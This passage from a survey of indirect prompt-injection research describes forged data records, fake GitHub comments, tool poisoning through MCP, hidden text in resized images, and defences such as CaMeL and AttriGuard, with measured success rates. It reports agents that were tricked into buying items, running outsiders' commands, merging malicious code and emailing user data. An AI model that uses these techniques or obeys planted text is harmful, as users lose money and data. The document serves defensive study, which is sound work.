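|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8 | 41.8 | 100.0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 83.0 | 40.3 | 100.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 81.2 | 34.3 | 33.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 83.9 | 37.3 | 60.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 84.8 | 31.3 | 33.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.9 | 43.3 | 93.3 |

The differences between models on web pages may be less reliable than they look. All the success rates in that column are multiples of one fifteenth, so they may come from as few as 15 attacks per model. The JSON results vary less between models, and no model resisted the JSON attacks well.

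Changing the punctuation made little difference in JSON. On GPT-5.2, the attack succeeded 35.8% to 43.3% of the time, whether it used escaped quotation marks or one of several substitutes, such as dollar signs. On web pages, imitation delimiters succeeded 20.0% to 53.3% of the time, compared with 100% for the real ones.

Across the six models, a complete fake JSON record succeeded 31.3% to 43.3% of the time, while fake fields that did not form a valid record succeeded 11.8% to 20.0% of the time. This suggests that models rely more on a record's overall shape than on its exact punctuation.

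Choi and colleagues then tested complete agents in AgentDojo, using GPT-5.2. With no added defence, instruction injection succeeded 0.2% of the time and data injection 49.1%. The comparison is uneven because the 935 instruction attacks came with the benchmark, which dates from 2024, while the researchers wrote the 108 data attacks for this study. Instruction attacks adapted to GPT-5.2 might have succeeded more often.

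### Demonstrations on real products

Choi and colleagues also staged three attacks on products that people use, the first against agents that operate a web browser. These agents work from a summary of the page in which software gives each button and passage of text an identifier. A product review contained text imitating an entry in this summary, with the same identifier as the purchase button. When a user asked the agent to summarize the reviews, it tried to open more of them and clicked the purchase button instead.

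This worked on Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and the open-source Nanobrowser. It failed on OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, which uses random identifiers that the reviewer could not predict.

The second attack worked on three coding agents: Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. The user asked the agent to apply a fix that a project's maintainer had recommended in an online discussion. An outsider's comment contained what looked like a separate comment by a maintainer, and the agent ran the command in it. The user had sensibly limited the agent to the maintainer's advice, but the agent mistook the outsider's text for the maintainer's.

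In the third, the same three agents had to review a proposed code change and merge it into the project if it was sound. The attacker's description of the change imitated the agent's record of fetching the code and included a harmless version of that code. The agent reviewed the harmless version and merged the real, malicious code without reading it.

User approval did not prevent these attacks. Claude in Chrome asked for permission to click on the website but did not name the button. The coding agents asked before running commands, but they repeated their own mistakes when explaining why, for example by claiming that a maintainer had recommended the command. In the merge example, the request identified the proposed change but not the code the agent had reviewed. A careful user could have checked the original pages, though that would defeat much of the purpose of using an agent.

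Approval would help more if the user saw facts that the attacker could not influence. The browser software could determine which button the identifier belonged to, and GitHub's records showed who had posted the comment. If ordinary software had put these facts on the approval screen, the user would have had a reasonable chance of noticing the problem.

The demonstrations show that the attacks are possible but do not give a success rate for each product. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic acknowledged the reports, and the products may have changed since. Keeping the formats secret offers limited protection, because Choi and colleagues could observe many of them in the agents' own output or in open-source code.

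### Defences against forged records

The researchers repeated the AgentDojo attacks with several existing defences and one of their own. Instruction injection still almost never succeeded, but the results for data injection varied widely:

| Defence | How it works | Data injection success |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 49.1% |
| Input filter (Llama Prompt Guard 2) | Looks for planted commands in incoming text | 50.0% |
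| Output filter (AlignmentCheck) | A model checks that actions fit the user's request | 45.4% |
| Planning first (IsolateGPT) | The agent plans its steps before it reads outside data | 40.7% |
| Random suffixes | Software adds unpredictable characters to field names | 28.7% |
| Separate reader (CaMeL without policies) | A model with no access to tools reads the untrusted data | 25.0% |
| Data-flow tracking (CaMeL, normal) | Software tracks untrusted values and limits their use | 23.1% |
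| Rules for actions (Progent) | Software blocks tool calls that break set rules | 22.2% |
| Strict data-flow tracking (CaMeL, strict) | Software also tracks indirect influence | 0% |

The input filter detected none of the 108 data attacks, though it caught 326 of the 935 instruction attacks. A forged record contains nothing that looks like a command to override the user. The output filter approved 94 of the data attacks and referred the other 14 to a human, but it gave the right reason for only one referral. This filter compares the agent's actions with the user's request, so a payment to the wrong account still looks like paying a bill.

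Having a separate model read the untrusted data keeps commands from reaching the model that chooses the actions. That separate model can still extract a forged value, which the main model then uses. Normal data-flow tracking should have caught more of these cases, but CaMeL's software lost the labels on some untrusted values. Choi and colleagues reported this as a bug, so the 23.1% may underestimate what the design can achieve.

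Strict tracking stopped every attack, but the agent using it completed only 36.5% of its tasks when nobody was attacking it, compared with 86.5% for the undefended agent. That makes strict tracking hard to recommend for everyday use, although it might make sense for a few dangerous actions. The agent completed 81.4% of its tasks with Progent and 83.3% with random suffixes.

One defence adds a random suffix to field names for the current task, changing "sender" to something like "sender_f7x9k2". If each of the six characters is a lower-case letter or a digit, there are about 2.2 billion ($36^6$) possible suffixes. In the tests without an agent, this defence cut attack success on JSON to between 0.0% and 3.0% and barely affected most models' accuracy. Both Claude models lost some accuracy, with Opus 4.5 falling from 81.2% to 74.1%.

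The suffix's secrecy does not fully explain this result, because the attack success rate on JSON stayed at or below 3.0% even when the attacker had the correct suffix. The instruction to trust only fields with the right suffix may also have made the models more careful in general. On web pages, where the defence replaced the identifiers themselves, a correct guess raised the success rate to between 60.0% and 100.0%, while attacks with a wrong guess never succeeded.

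The agents remained vulnerable to attacks that did not depend on a particular field. For example, an agent adding up a list of transactions might include a forged one despite its wrong suffix. Random names also cannot protect formats without named fields, such as ordinary prose.

Stripping punctuation from the untrusted fields also reduced attack success, to between 0.0% and 3.0% on JSON and between 0.0% and 26.7% on web pages. But many characters can pass for delimiters, so the software had to remove a wide range of them, which damaged web addresses and file paths that the models needed. Even without an attack, the models' accuracy fell by about 10 to 17 percentage points on JSON and about 17 to 31 points on web pages.

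### Restricting what a field can contain

A schema can limit values as well as mark boundaries. OWASP advises programmers to convert a visitor's input to a number, a date, a yes-or-no value or an item from a fixed list where they can, because such a value is safe to insert into a command. This advice also applies to language models, since ordinary software can convert the input before it reaches the model.

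A field with $n$ possible values can carry at most $\log_2 n$ bits of information. A yes-or-no field carries at most one bit, a date within a given year about 8.5, and an eight-digit account number about 27. None of these fields can hold a planted command. *Twin Agent* (2026) describes systems that use this limit by having one model read the untrusted content and pass only a restricted version to another model that can act on it.

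A small field can still do a lot of harm. One bit can mark a fraudulent invoice as approved. *SPA* gives the example of an agent that follows exactly the steps the user intended but sends the money to a bank account chosen by an attacker. The account number can have the right length and contain only digits.

Yu, Cheng and Liu restrict tool results that have no suitable schema. Before the agent calls a tool, a model specifies the expected data, its format and the limits on its values. For example, an age might have to be a number from 0 to 120. After the call, the model extracts only the data that fits this description and discards the rest. An agent looking up someone's email address therefore never receives the comments field in the contact record.

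This does not work when the agent needs a long text, such as an email it has to summarise. For these cases, a second check gives the text to a model and watches whether the model tries to call a tool. If it does, the model removes the words that seem to have caused the call. The table shows the results for both steps together, in per cent, with attack success measured on the strongest of the three attacks:

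| Model | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, parsing and check | Tasks completed without an attack, no defence | Tasks completed without an attack, parsing and check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 26.5 | 0.5 | 61.9 | 48.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 22.2 | 0.0 | 49.5 | 28.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 29.8 | 0.1 | 83.5 | 45.4 |

Attack success rates were very low, but the agents completed far fewer tasks. Part of the loss came from the second check, which sometimes removed information the agent needed. With parsing alone on gpt-oss-120b, 4.5% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 54.6% of its tasks. On Qwen3-32B, giving the parsing model the whole conversation and leaving out the second check raised task completion to 72.2%.

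"Parsing" is slightly misleading here because a language model extracts the data. It reads the raw tool result and could mistake a forged record for a real one, as CaMeL's separate reader did. The three attacks were also standard ones that did not adapt to the defence.

Yu, Cheng and Liu also acknowledge that parsing will accept false data in the correct format. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a doctor, and the agent looks up the doctor's email address. If the result contains an attacker's address instead, the money will go to the attacker. A fixed list of recipients that the user has approved would reject the address, but an attacker could still get the agent to pay the wrong person on the list.

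## Tool results

A false email address for the doctor would reach the agent under the same role label as the true one. The tool label only shows that the agent called a tool and the application added the output to the model's input. It doesn't show who wrote the output, which could have come from a program the developer chose or from anyone with a website.

### Four kinds of result

| Tool result | Who decides what it contains | What it establishes if the tool works properly |
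|---|---|---|
| A calculator's answer | The program, given the numbers it receives | The answer is right for those numbers |
| A web search result | The site's owner and anyone who can post there | The page contained this text when the search engine read it |
| A comment from GitHub's official interface | Whoever posted the comment | This account posted this text |
| A reply from another company's server | Whoever runs the server | The server sent this reply |

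Of all tools, the calculator comes closest to deserving the trust models tend to place in it, but its answer is only as reliable as its inputs.

A search engine returns pages that other people wrote. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists site owners, contributors and adversaries among the people who can embed instructions in a web page. An honest shop that publishes customer reviews can therefore unknowingly pass on instructions that a stranger planted in a review.

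Results from an official interface are easier to misjudge. When a tool fetches a GitHub comment, the result comes from a well-known company and follows a published schema. This is good evidence for the account name and the time of posting, which GitHub records itself, but it is no evidence for what the comment claims, because anyone with an account can comment on most public projects. In one case, a genuine GitHub comment from an outsider misled three coding agents.

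When a tool runs on another company's server, that company decides what the tool returns. An exchange-rate server could return rates that nobody looked up, and the reply would look the same as a genuine one. GitHub's records can help an agent check on a commenter, but the agent has no separate record to check the supplier against, so it has to consider the supplier's competence and interests.

### Tool descriptions and the Model Context Protocol

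Each tool's name, description and schema also enter the model's input. The developer usually wrote this text for tools they built, and the supplier wrote it for tools from elsewhere.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect AI applications to outside tools, has made the second case common. Felendler, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) explain how it works in *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution*. An application connects to one or more MCP servers, and each server sends the names, descriptions and schemas of its tools. When the model selects a tool, the server runs it and returns the result. The protocol doesn't specify how much of this text the model should see, but applications usually put the full schemas and outputs into the model's input.

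Attackers can hide instructions in a tool's description, which researchers call tool poisoning. The description is normally in the model's input before the user asks for anything, even if the agent never uses the tool, whereas an instruction planted in a search result reaches the model only if the agent runs the search. The description may also appear under a more trusted label. In OpenAI's harmony format, the list of functions is part of the developer message, so text written by a tool's supplier can appear under the developer's label.

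A model can't ignore all the instructions in a tool's description, since it has to follow some of them to use the tool. A developer who connects a weather service presumably wants the model to follow the supplier's advice on how to write dates. This delegation covers how to call that tool, but not instructions about the user's files, other tools or what to tell the user.

Suppliers can also change a tool's description after a developer has approved it. Felendler and colleagues cite earlier research on such changes, and on attackers who impersonate legitimate tools in MCP registries. Approval of one description shouldn't extend to its replacement, and ordinary software can compare the two texts and flag any difference for the developer to review. This check would miss a server that keeps its description but starts returning different results.

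A newer way of using MCP keeps more of this text away from the model. The model writes a program that calls the tools, the program runs in a separate environment, and only the final result goes back to the model. For example, a program could add up a column in a very large file without the model reading the file. However, Felendler and colleagues identify 16 classes of attack on this design. An attack can arrive through an error message. When a tool fails, the application commonly returns the error word for word so that the model can correct its program, and a malicious server can put any text in that error.

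### Planted instructions on live websites

In April 2026, Google reported on a search for planted instructions in Common Crawl, a public archive that takes monthly snapshots of 2 to 3 billion web pages. Its researchers first looked for common phrases, such as those that tell an AI to disregard its instructions. Most pages with these phrases were harmless, and many were articles about prompt injection, so the researchers then used Google's Gemini model to assess the intent of each passage and whether it belonged on the page, and people checked the results.

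Much of the rest was not very dangerous either. Some site owners had planted jokes, such as an instruction to change the assistant's tone. Others asked AI systems to add useful context to summaries, promote a business or stay off the site. Google also found a small number of attempts to steal data and some commands to delete the user's files, but these were mostly crude and looked like individual experiments or pranks.

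The number of malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google did not publish the counts, so the increase could be a few dozen cases or tens of thousands. It also did not report whether it had adjusted for the size of the snapshots, and a larger snapshot would contain more cases even if attacks were no more common. The archive excludes most social media, where others have observed planted instructions.

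In the same month, the security company Forcepoint published Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, which describes ten websites whose text targets AI systems. One gives detailed steps for sending $5,000 through PayPal. Others contain instructions to reveal a secret access key, direct donations to a payment link, or delete what may be a folder of backups.

Several of these pages use formats that look official. One puts its command inside markers that resemble a system notice, and another includes a control code with Anthropic's name in it, intended to make AI systems refuse to respond. The donation request is in metadata tags that look like a standard for giving AI systems instructions.

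Sewani considers the examples proof that attackers are using indirect prompt injection, but he does not document an agent that obeyed one. Some of the ten examples look more like jokes than attacks, such as the instructions to write a poem about corn and to use the word "cows" repeatedly in any summary.

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, counted 22 techniques among the attacks it detected on websites. It also reported the first case it had seen of planted text meant to get an advertisement past an AI reviewer. Google and Forcepoint began their searches with stock phrases, so they would miss attacks with unfamiliar wording and pages that contain false facts but no commands.

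### Two campaigns and 26 models

*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, from Zscaler, another security company, comes closer to measuring what such pages can achieve. Its researchers found two campaigns on the live web and tested 26 models on them.

The first campaign used fake documentation for a Python library. The attacker filled the page with search terms so that an agent looking for help would find it. In off-screen text, the attacker presented a $3 developer licence as the way to fix an error. The attacker repeated this claim in JSON-LD, a metadata format that helps search engines interpret websites, and added a payment link.

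Zscaler gave its test agent a web browser and a payment tool with no spending limit, and told it to decide which tools to use. No real money was at risk. Four models made the payment: Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.2 90B Vision, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The page relied on a false claim as well as an instruction. An agent that believes a licence is necessary may decide to buy it as part of the user's task, even if it would refuse a command from a stranger. Zscaler suggests that agents may give structured metadata more weight than ordinary page text. It did not test the page without the metadata, so its results can't show whether the format helped.

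In the second campaign, a fake website impersonated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. Its metadata named the real company's website as the publisher, and hidden text instructed AI systems to treat the fake site as the official one. Zscaler asked the models which sites they would trust for DeBank, under three conditions:

| What the model received | Models that judged the fake site genuine |
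|---|---|
| The fake site and the official site | None |
| The fake site and other web sources, without the official site | GPT-5.4 |
| The fake site alone | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

No model made the mistake when it could compare against the official site, which the attacker could not influence. Readers can't use the table to rank the two models that failed, because each failed under a different condition. Zscaler also did not report how many times it ran each test, and a model that avoided the mistake once might make it on another run.

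It is unclear whether either campaign has made money from an AI agent. Zscaler reports only the payments made in its own sandbox, although OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the organisation's incident monitor, attributes financial losses to the campaigns. The attacker's cryptocurrency address had received money, but in larger amounts than this page requested, and Zscaler thinks those payments may have come from earlier attacks. The page also showed its payment options to human visitors, so any victim may have been human.

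### Developers' own figures

Developers publish attack success rates in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. The figures are hard to compare because the attackers, the number of tries and the tasks differ.

OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-Red, a model it had trained to find successful attacks. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, which covers an August 2026 update to the system card, GPT-Red succeeded in about 0.05% of its direct attacks, where the user is the attacker. In OpenAI's tests of indirect attacks, the average success rate was 3.77% against Sol, and the rates for the related models Terra and Luna were 3.32% and 2.94%.

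These percentages are shares of individual attempts, so they don't measure how often an attacker who kept trying would succeed. They also come from OpenAI's test environments and are not the probability of a breach in a real product.

Attacks can succeed much more often when attackers get more tries. The blog SuperAlign reproduces Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6, a February 2026 model that newer ones have since replaced. It reports that attacks on an agent operating a graphical interface without extra safeguards succeeded 17.8% of the time with one try and 78.6% with 200. With safeguards, the rate after 200 tries was 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, no attack succeeded within 200 tries, with or without safeguards.

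If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, about eight attempts would have been enough to reach 78.6%. The attackers had 200, which suggests that some situations were easy to exploit and that nearly every attempt failed in others. The graphical agent may face different risks from a text-only agent, because screenshots can carry instructions too.

In a 9 September update to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI noted that the absence of observed failures in its alignment tests does not establish that a model is reliable across settings. A low rate of successful injection has the same limitation.

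### LivePI

*LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026) independently tested OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent, in May 2026. The agent ran on a real virtual machine with web access, files, test accounts for email and chat, and a cryptocurrency wallet with a small balance. The attacker wanted the agent to send out wallet files, send out a summary of the inbox, turn off the firewall and security updates, run an untrusted script, or transfer cryptocurrency.

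Zhao and colleagues wrote the attacks in advance. There were 169 cases, and the attacker could not revise a text that failed. An attack counted as successful only if the planted content affected what the agent did and the attacker's goal was achieved. GPT-5.3 judged this from a record of each run, and the researchers also checked for evidence such as sent emails, transactions and changed settings. These are the success rates in per cent:

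| Where the attack was | Cases | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | GPT-5.3-Codex | GLM-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 15 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Email | 50 | 2 | 6 | 20 | 6 | 12 |
| Local file | 50 | 0 | 12 | 34 | 50 | 30 |
| Web tutorial | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Code repository | 4 | 50 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| All cases | 169 | 10.7 | 16.6 | 27.2 | 27.8 | 29.6 |

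The totals combine different problems. OpenClaw gave emails, files and web pages a tool label, but it gave group-chat messages the user label, even when they came from a stranger. The attackers in the group chats also addressed the agent directly, and all five models obeyed them every time. That result reflects the application's faulty labeling more than how models treat tool results.

The repository attacks hid harmful behaviour in code that ran when the agent installed or imported a package, so the model didn't have to obey any planted text. With only four cases, those percentages are also very imprecise.

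Only the emails, files and tutorials delivered planted instructions as tool results. Across those 150 cases, the attack success rate was 18.0% against GPT-5.3-Codex, 0.7% against Claude Opus 4.6, 20.7% against Gemini 3.1 Pro, 6.0% against Kimi K2.5 and 18.7% against GLM-5. Of Claude Opus 4.6's 18 failures overall, one occurred in these cases and 15 in the group chats.

The user's request may explain some of the differences between tool results. For the local file, the user asked the agent to complete a to-do list in order, which delegated some authority to the list. No sensible reading of that request included turning off the firewall, but a model could more easily mistake it for part of the task. Delegation can't be the whole explanation, because the user also asked the agent to follow the steps in the web tutorial, and four of the five models resisted every attack there.

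Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that repeated runs would measure the uncertainty better, and that the judge came from the same family as one of the models it judged. They also built a defence that searches incoming text for suspicious patterns and checks each tool call against rules. With GPT-5.3-Codex, this defence stopped every attack in the test and interrupted only 9 of 899 tool calls during harmless work. But they designed the rules for the kinds of attack in LivePI, so they caution against treating this result as evidence of general protection.

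### Attackers who adapt

Testing against a fixed set of attacks tends to make a defence look better than it is. The model may have trained on the same attacks or very similar ones, and the designer may keep adjusting the defence until the known attacks fail. The test results then don't show how the system will respond to an attack that someone creates after studying the system.

Success rates can differ greatly even between well-known kinds of attack. In *AttriGuard*, He, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash without any added defence. Two standard attacks that openly told the model to disregard its instructions succeeded 1.5% and 0.2% of the time. Two others that posed as messages from the user each succeeded about 33% of the time. Testing only the first two attacks would have made the model look almost immune.

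In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues tested how well defences hold up against attackers who adapt to them. In an automated version of their approach, one program keeps a varied collection of promising texts, and a language model revises some of them. A scoring step tries each revision on the defended system and measures how close it came to the attacker's goal. This loop repeats until an attack succeeds or the attacker runs out of tries.

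Keeping a test set secret partly solves the problem. Many developers use ART, a benchmark based on a public competition with 1.8 million attack submissions, and its organisers keep most of the attacks private so that nobody can train on them. But even a secret test contains attacks that people wrote against earlier systems, rather than those an adaptive attacker would develop against the current one.

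Adaptive tests can overstate the danger in everyday use, because the attacker in them often knows exactly how the defence works, what the user has asked for and which actions the defence blocked. A stranger who emails somebody else's assistant usually sees none of this. But an attacker who can buy the same product can practise on their own copy, so a developer can't assume that real attackers will know as little about the defence as the people who wrote a fixed test.

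### AttriGuard

AttriGuard (He et al., March 2026) is a defence designed specifically for tool results. It checks whether the agent would still take an action if the text in the tool result had less power to direct the agent, whereas most detectors look for suspicious text.

Suppose a user asks an agent to pay an invoice, and one of the emails it reads contains an instruction to forward confidential mail. If the agent proposes a tool call to forward the mail, AttriGuard checks the call before it runs by giving the same model a second version of the history. The user's request and the agent's earlier actions are unchanged, but another model has rewritten the tool results to weaken any instructions in them. If the model no longer proposes to forward the mail, AttriGuard blocks the call, returns a warning and prompts the agent to continue with the user's task. The model should propose the payment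 with either version, because the user asked for it.

The rewriting has up to three steps. The first turns structured data such as JSON into ordinary sentences. The second changes commands into descriptions, so "you should send the report" becomes "the text recommends sending the report". The third, used only in the strictest setting, weakens claims that an action is necessary, so "payment is required" might become "the text describes payment as relevant". All three steps should keep the facts that the agent needs.

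He and colleagues define the influence they want to detect as

$$CE_t(c) = \log p_t(c) - \log p_t^{(0)}(c),$$

where $p_t(c)$ is the probability that the agent proposes tool call $c$ at step $t$, and $p_t^{(0)}(c)$ is the probability if the tool results could supply facts but could not steer the agent. A large value means that the agent is making the call mainly because of the tool results. Companies that sell access to models usually don't reveal these probabilities, so AttriGuard only checks whether a matching call appears in the second run. If the tool is the same but the arguments differ, a language model decides whether the call still fits the user's request.

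The agent still acts on the original tool results because rewriting can lose details. In tests without attacks, GPT-4.1-mini completed 70.6% of its tasks under the normal design and 61.8% when it worked only from the rewritten text.

In AgentDojo tests with four models, AttriGuard reduced the success rate of four kinds of fixed attack to zero or nearly zero. When there was no attack, Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 67.4% of its tasks with the defence and 57.6% without it. Llama 3.3 70B did worse with the defence, completing 54.3% of its tasks instead of 59.8%. Its completion rate fell by about 20 points on the travel tasks, which needed long series of tool calls. CaMeL, the data-flow tracking design, stopped all the fixed attacks, but the two models completed only 38.0% and 37.0% of their tasks with it.

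The researchers then adapted the method of Nasr and colleagues to attack several defences. They chose 61 cases and gave the attacker 200 tries at each. The attacker knew how the defence worked and could see which calls it had blocked. The table gives the percentage of cases in which an attack succeeded:

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Flash, fixed | Gemini 2.5 Flash, adaptive | Llama 3.3 70B, fixed | Llama 3.3 70B, adaptive |
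|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard (a trained detector) | 4.9 | 52.5 | 0.0 | 55.7 |
| PromptArmor (a model removes planted instructions) | 0.0 | 29.5 | 0.0 | 41.0 |
| MELON (a detector) | 0.0 | 82.0 | not tested | not tested |
| Meta SecAlign (additional training) | not tested | not tested | 1.6 | 24.6 |
| AttriGuard | 0.0 | 6.6 | 0.0 | 9.8 |

MELON and PromptArmor both stopped every fixed attack against Gemini, but against an adaptive attacker MELON failed in 82% of cases and PromptArmor in 30%. When the attacker was allowed up to 500 tries, MELON's failure rate rose to 90.2%, while AttriGuard's stayed at 6.6%.

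AttriGuard's 6.6% is 4 failures in 61 cases, so the true rate for similar cases could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 16%. The researchers used the strictest rewriting setting in the adaptive test but a milder one when they measured task completion. On GPT-4.1-mini, the strictest setting reduced task completion from 70.6% to 67.6%, so an agent with this much protection might complete slightly fewer tasks than the main results suggest.

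Because AttriGuard runs the model twice, the average task took 32 seconds on Gemini and 41 on Llama, compared with 11 and 14 without a defence. With CaMeL, it took 165 and 105 seconds. AttriGuard can also block legitimate actions, especially in long tasks, because every tool call must pass the check. Instead of blocking a suspicious call automatically, He and colleagues suggest asking the user about it.

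Every successful adaptive attack was meant to make the agent visit a particular website. The attacker could do this without a command, just by hinting that the site had more information, because looking it up could plausibly help with the user's task. The agent therefore proposed the visit in both runs, and AttriGuard allowed it.

The same weakness affects tasks in which the user delegates decisions to outside text. The researchers excluded cases where the user had authorised that text to fully determine the harmful action, such as a request to complete a to-do list that an attacker could edit. They also excluded attacks that only changed what the agent wrote and involved no tool. These exclusions removed 62 of the 944 attack cases in AgentDojo.

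AttriGuard probably wouldn't stop a payment to a forged account number either. If the user has asked the agent to pay an invoice, the agent needs the account number from the tool result, and the rewriting is supposed to preserve it. Both runs would then propose the same payment to the forged number.

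## Text inside images and screenshots

AttriGuard rewrites only text, so it must transcribe any text in an image before rephrasing it. Agents that operate a computer often work from screenshots, and a screenshot of a web page includes whatever strangers have written there.

### How an image becomes input

Bagdasaryan, Hsieh and colleagues (2023), in *Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs*, outline how LLaVA, an early open model, accepts pictures. An image encoder, a neural network trained on pictures, turns the image into vectors. LLaVA's encoder is a version of OpenAI's CLIP that cuts the image into squares, or patches, 14 pixels wide. A picture 224 pixels wide and high therefore becomes 16 rows of 16 patches. The encoder's layers combine information from different patches, so the vector for each patch also reflects its surroundings. A matrix then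 converts these vectors to the length that the language model uses for words. If $E$ turns text tokens into vectors, $V$ is the image encoder and $W$ is the matrix, the language model receives

$$E(\text{text}) \,\|\, W\,V(\text{image}),$$

a single sequence in which the image vectors stand next to the text vectors.

A model that can read a street name in a photograph can also read a command there. A filter that inspects only text will miss the command. *Reading Between the Pixels* (2026) also raises this possibility. The application could run optical character recognition (OCR), which transcribes writing in pictures, and filter the transcript, but the OCR software and the model may not pick up the same words.

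Images also have no equivalent of escaping, because letters in an image are just pixels. A developer could draw a border around untrusted text, but whoever supplied the image could have drawn similar borders in it.

Even inside the network, untrusted text is harder to isolate when it arrives as an image. In *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) planted a command in a document, telling the model to add a code to its answer. They gave the document to Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, either as text or as page images, and stopped all other positions in the sequence from drawing on those that held the command. This cut the attack success rate from 91% to zero for text, but only from 53% to 47% for images. The image rate reached zero only when they blocked the whole page, because the encoder had spread the command into the vectors for other parts of the page.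 If other models work the same way, software would have to cover an advertisement in a screenshot before encoding, because deleting the vectors for that area afterwards wouldn't reliably remove it.

### Visible writing, overlooked writing and altered pixels

The simplest attack uses visible writing. In 2021, OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons* reported that handwritten labels could fool CLIP, a model that matches pictures with descriptions. The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans* describes an apple that CLIP classified as an iPod because of a handwritten note reading "iPod". OpenAI called these typographic attacks and noted that they require only pen and paper. CLIP doesn't follow instructions, so the note worked as a false statement about the apple, much like data injection.

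People can also overlook writing because it is faint, tiny or legible only after software resizes the picture. Applications often shrink large pictures before passing them to a model. *Downscaling Attack and Defense* (2020) explains that resizing algorithms typically use only a small number of the original pixels. An attacker who controls those pixels can decide what the small version shows while the large one looks ordinary. Researchers first described this attack in 2017.

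An attacker can also influence a model by altering an image's pixels, without adding legible text. Bagdasaryan and colleagues adjusted pictures until two early models, LLaVA and PandaGPT, produced text the researchers chose. In one demonstration, the altered picture made LLaVA begin its response with a statement that it would talk like a pirate. This statement stayed in the conversation history, so later answers followed it. LLaVA could still answer questions about the picture's real content.

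Writing the command visibly on the picture had not worked on either model, so altering pixels can work even when visible text doesn't. OCR would find no text in a picture altered this way. But Bagdasaryan and colleagues needed full access to the models' weights, and they reported examples rather than success rates. They did not try to keep the changes small, and some looked like image-processing faults.

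### Hidden writing in real products

In August 2025, Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* demonstrated the resizing attack on Google's Gemini CLI. A user uploaded a harmless-looking picture. When the software shrank it, a planted instruction became legible, and the agent followed it by emailing the user's calendar data to the attacker. Trail of Bits had connected the agent to an outside service using a default configuration that approved every tool call, so nobody had to confirm the email.

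The attack also worked on other products, including Google Assistant on a phone and Vertex AI Studio, Google's site for developers. Vertex AI Studio displayed the large picture while the model received the small one, so even a careful user would not have seen what the model received. Trail of Bits recommends limiting the size of uploads instead of shrinking them. If an application has to transform a picture, it should show the user the result.

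Two months later, Chaikin and Sahib's *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* described a similar problem in Comet, Perplexity's AI browser. Users could screenshot a page and ask about it. When the page contained very faint text, Comet's assistant read it and followed it as a command. According to Chaikin and Sahib, the browser passed the extracted text to the model without distinguishing it from the user's question. They work for Brave, which makes a rival browser, and could not inspect Comet's code, so they were unsure how it extracted the text.

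These demonstrations are over a year old, and the products may have changed. In *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026) measured the resizing problem on newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. They generated 300 pictures of textured scenes, such as foliage and woven cloth, with commands hidden in the patterns. An attack succeeded if the model reported the hidden text in a shrunken picture but not in the 512-pixel-wide original.

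The average success rate across four models was 58.75% at a width of 64 pixels, 17.68% at 128 and 5.60% at 336. Zhao and colleagues used the smallest size as a stress test and do not claim that products generally shrink pictures that far. *Chameleon* (2025) reports 84.5% success for a resizing attack that revises each picture using the target model's responses, compared with 32.1% for fixed attacks.

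A model that reads a hidden command doesn't necessarily act on it. When Zhao and colleagues put their pictures on web pages, an agent running on Gemini 3 Flash noticed the hidden instruction in 67.67% of cases, compared with 37.33% at baseline. It took an action that served the attacker in 4.00% of cases, compared with 2.33% at baseline. If each rate covers the 300 test cases, that is 12 cases compared with 7, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

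Changing the resizing algorithm may not solve the problem. *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (2023) attributes the original attack to algorithms that give some pixels more weight than others, and lists area scaling, which averages neighbouring pixels, as a possible remedy. But when Zhao and colleagues tested defences, area scaling only reduced the attack success rate from 68% to 67%. Their images seem to hide text in broad areas of light and shade, which would survive averaging.

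A detector that compared the full picture with nine smaller versions did better. It rejected pictures in which text appeared consistently in the smaller versions but not in the full one, and cut the attack's success rate from 61.4% to 24.3%. Against an attacker who had retrained to evade it, the rate fell from 42.5% to 15.0%. The detector rejected none of the 70 harmless pictures in the main test. But it must examine ten versions of every picture, and Zhao and colleagues did not measure the resulting delay.

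### Agents that work from screenshots

An attacker can reach an agent that reads the screen by controlling just part of a website. *MIRAGE* (2026) studies attackers who can change only one legitimate area of a trusted page, such as an advertisement or a seller's product photo.

*VPI-Bench* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, 2025) contains 306 test cases built on copies of shopping, travel, news, messaging and email sites. The user gave the agent an ordinary task, and the attacker's text appeared in a pop-up, chat message or email. The attacker's goals included stealing private files and deleting data. Three language models judged from a record of each run whether the agent had completed the attacker's task, and their majority verdict agreed with human judgement 95% of the time.

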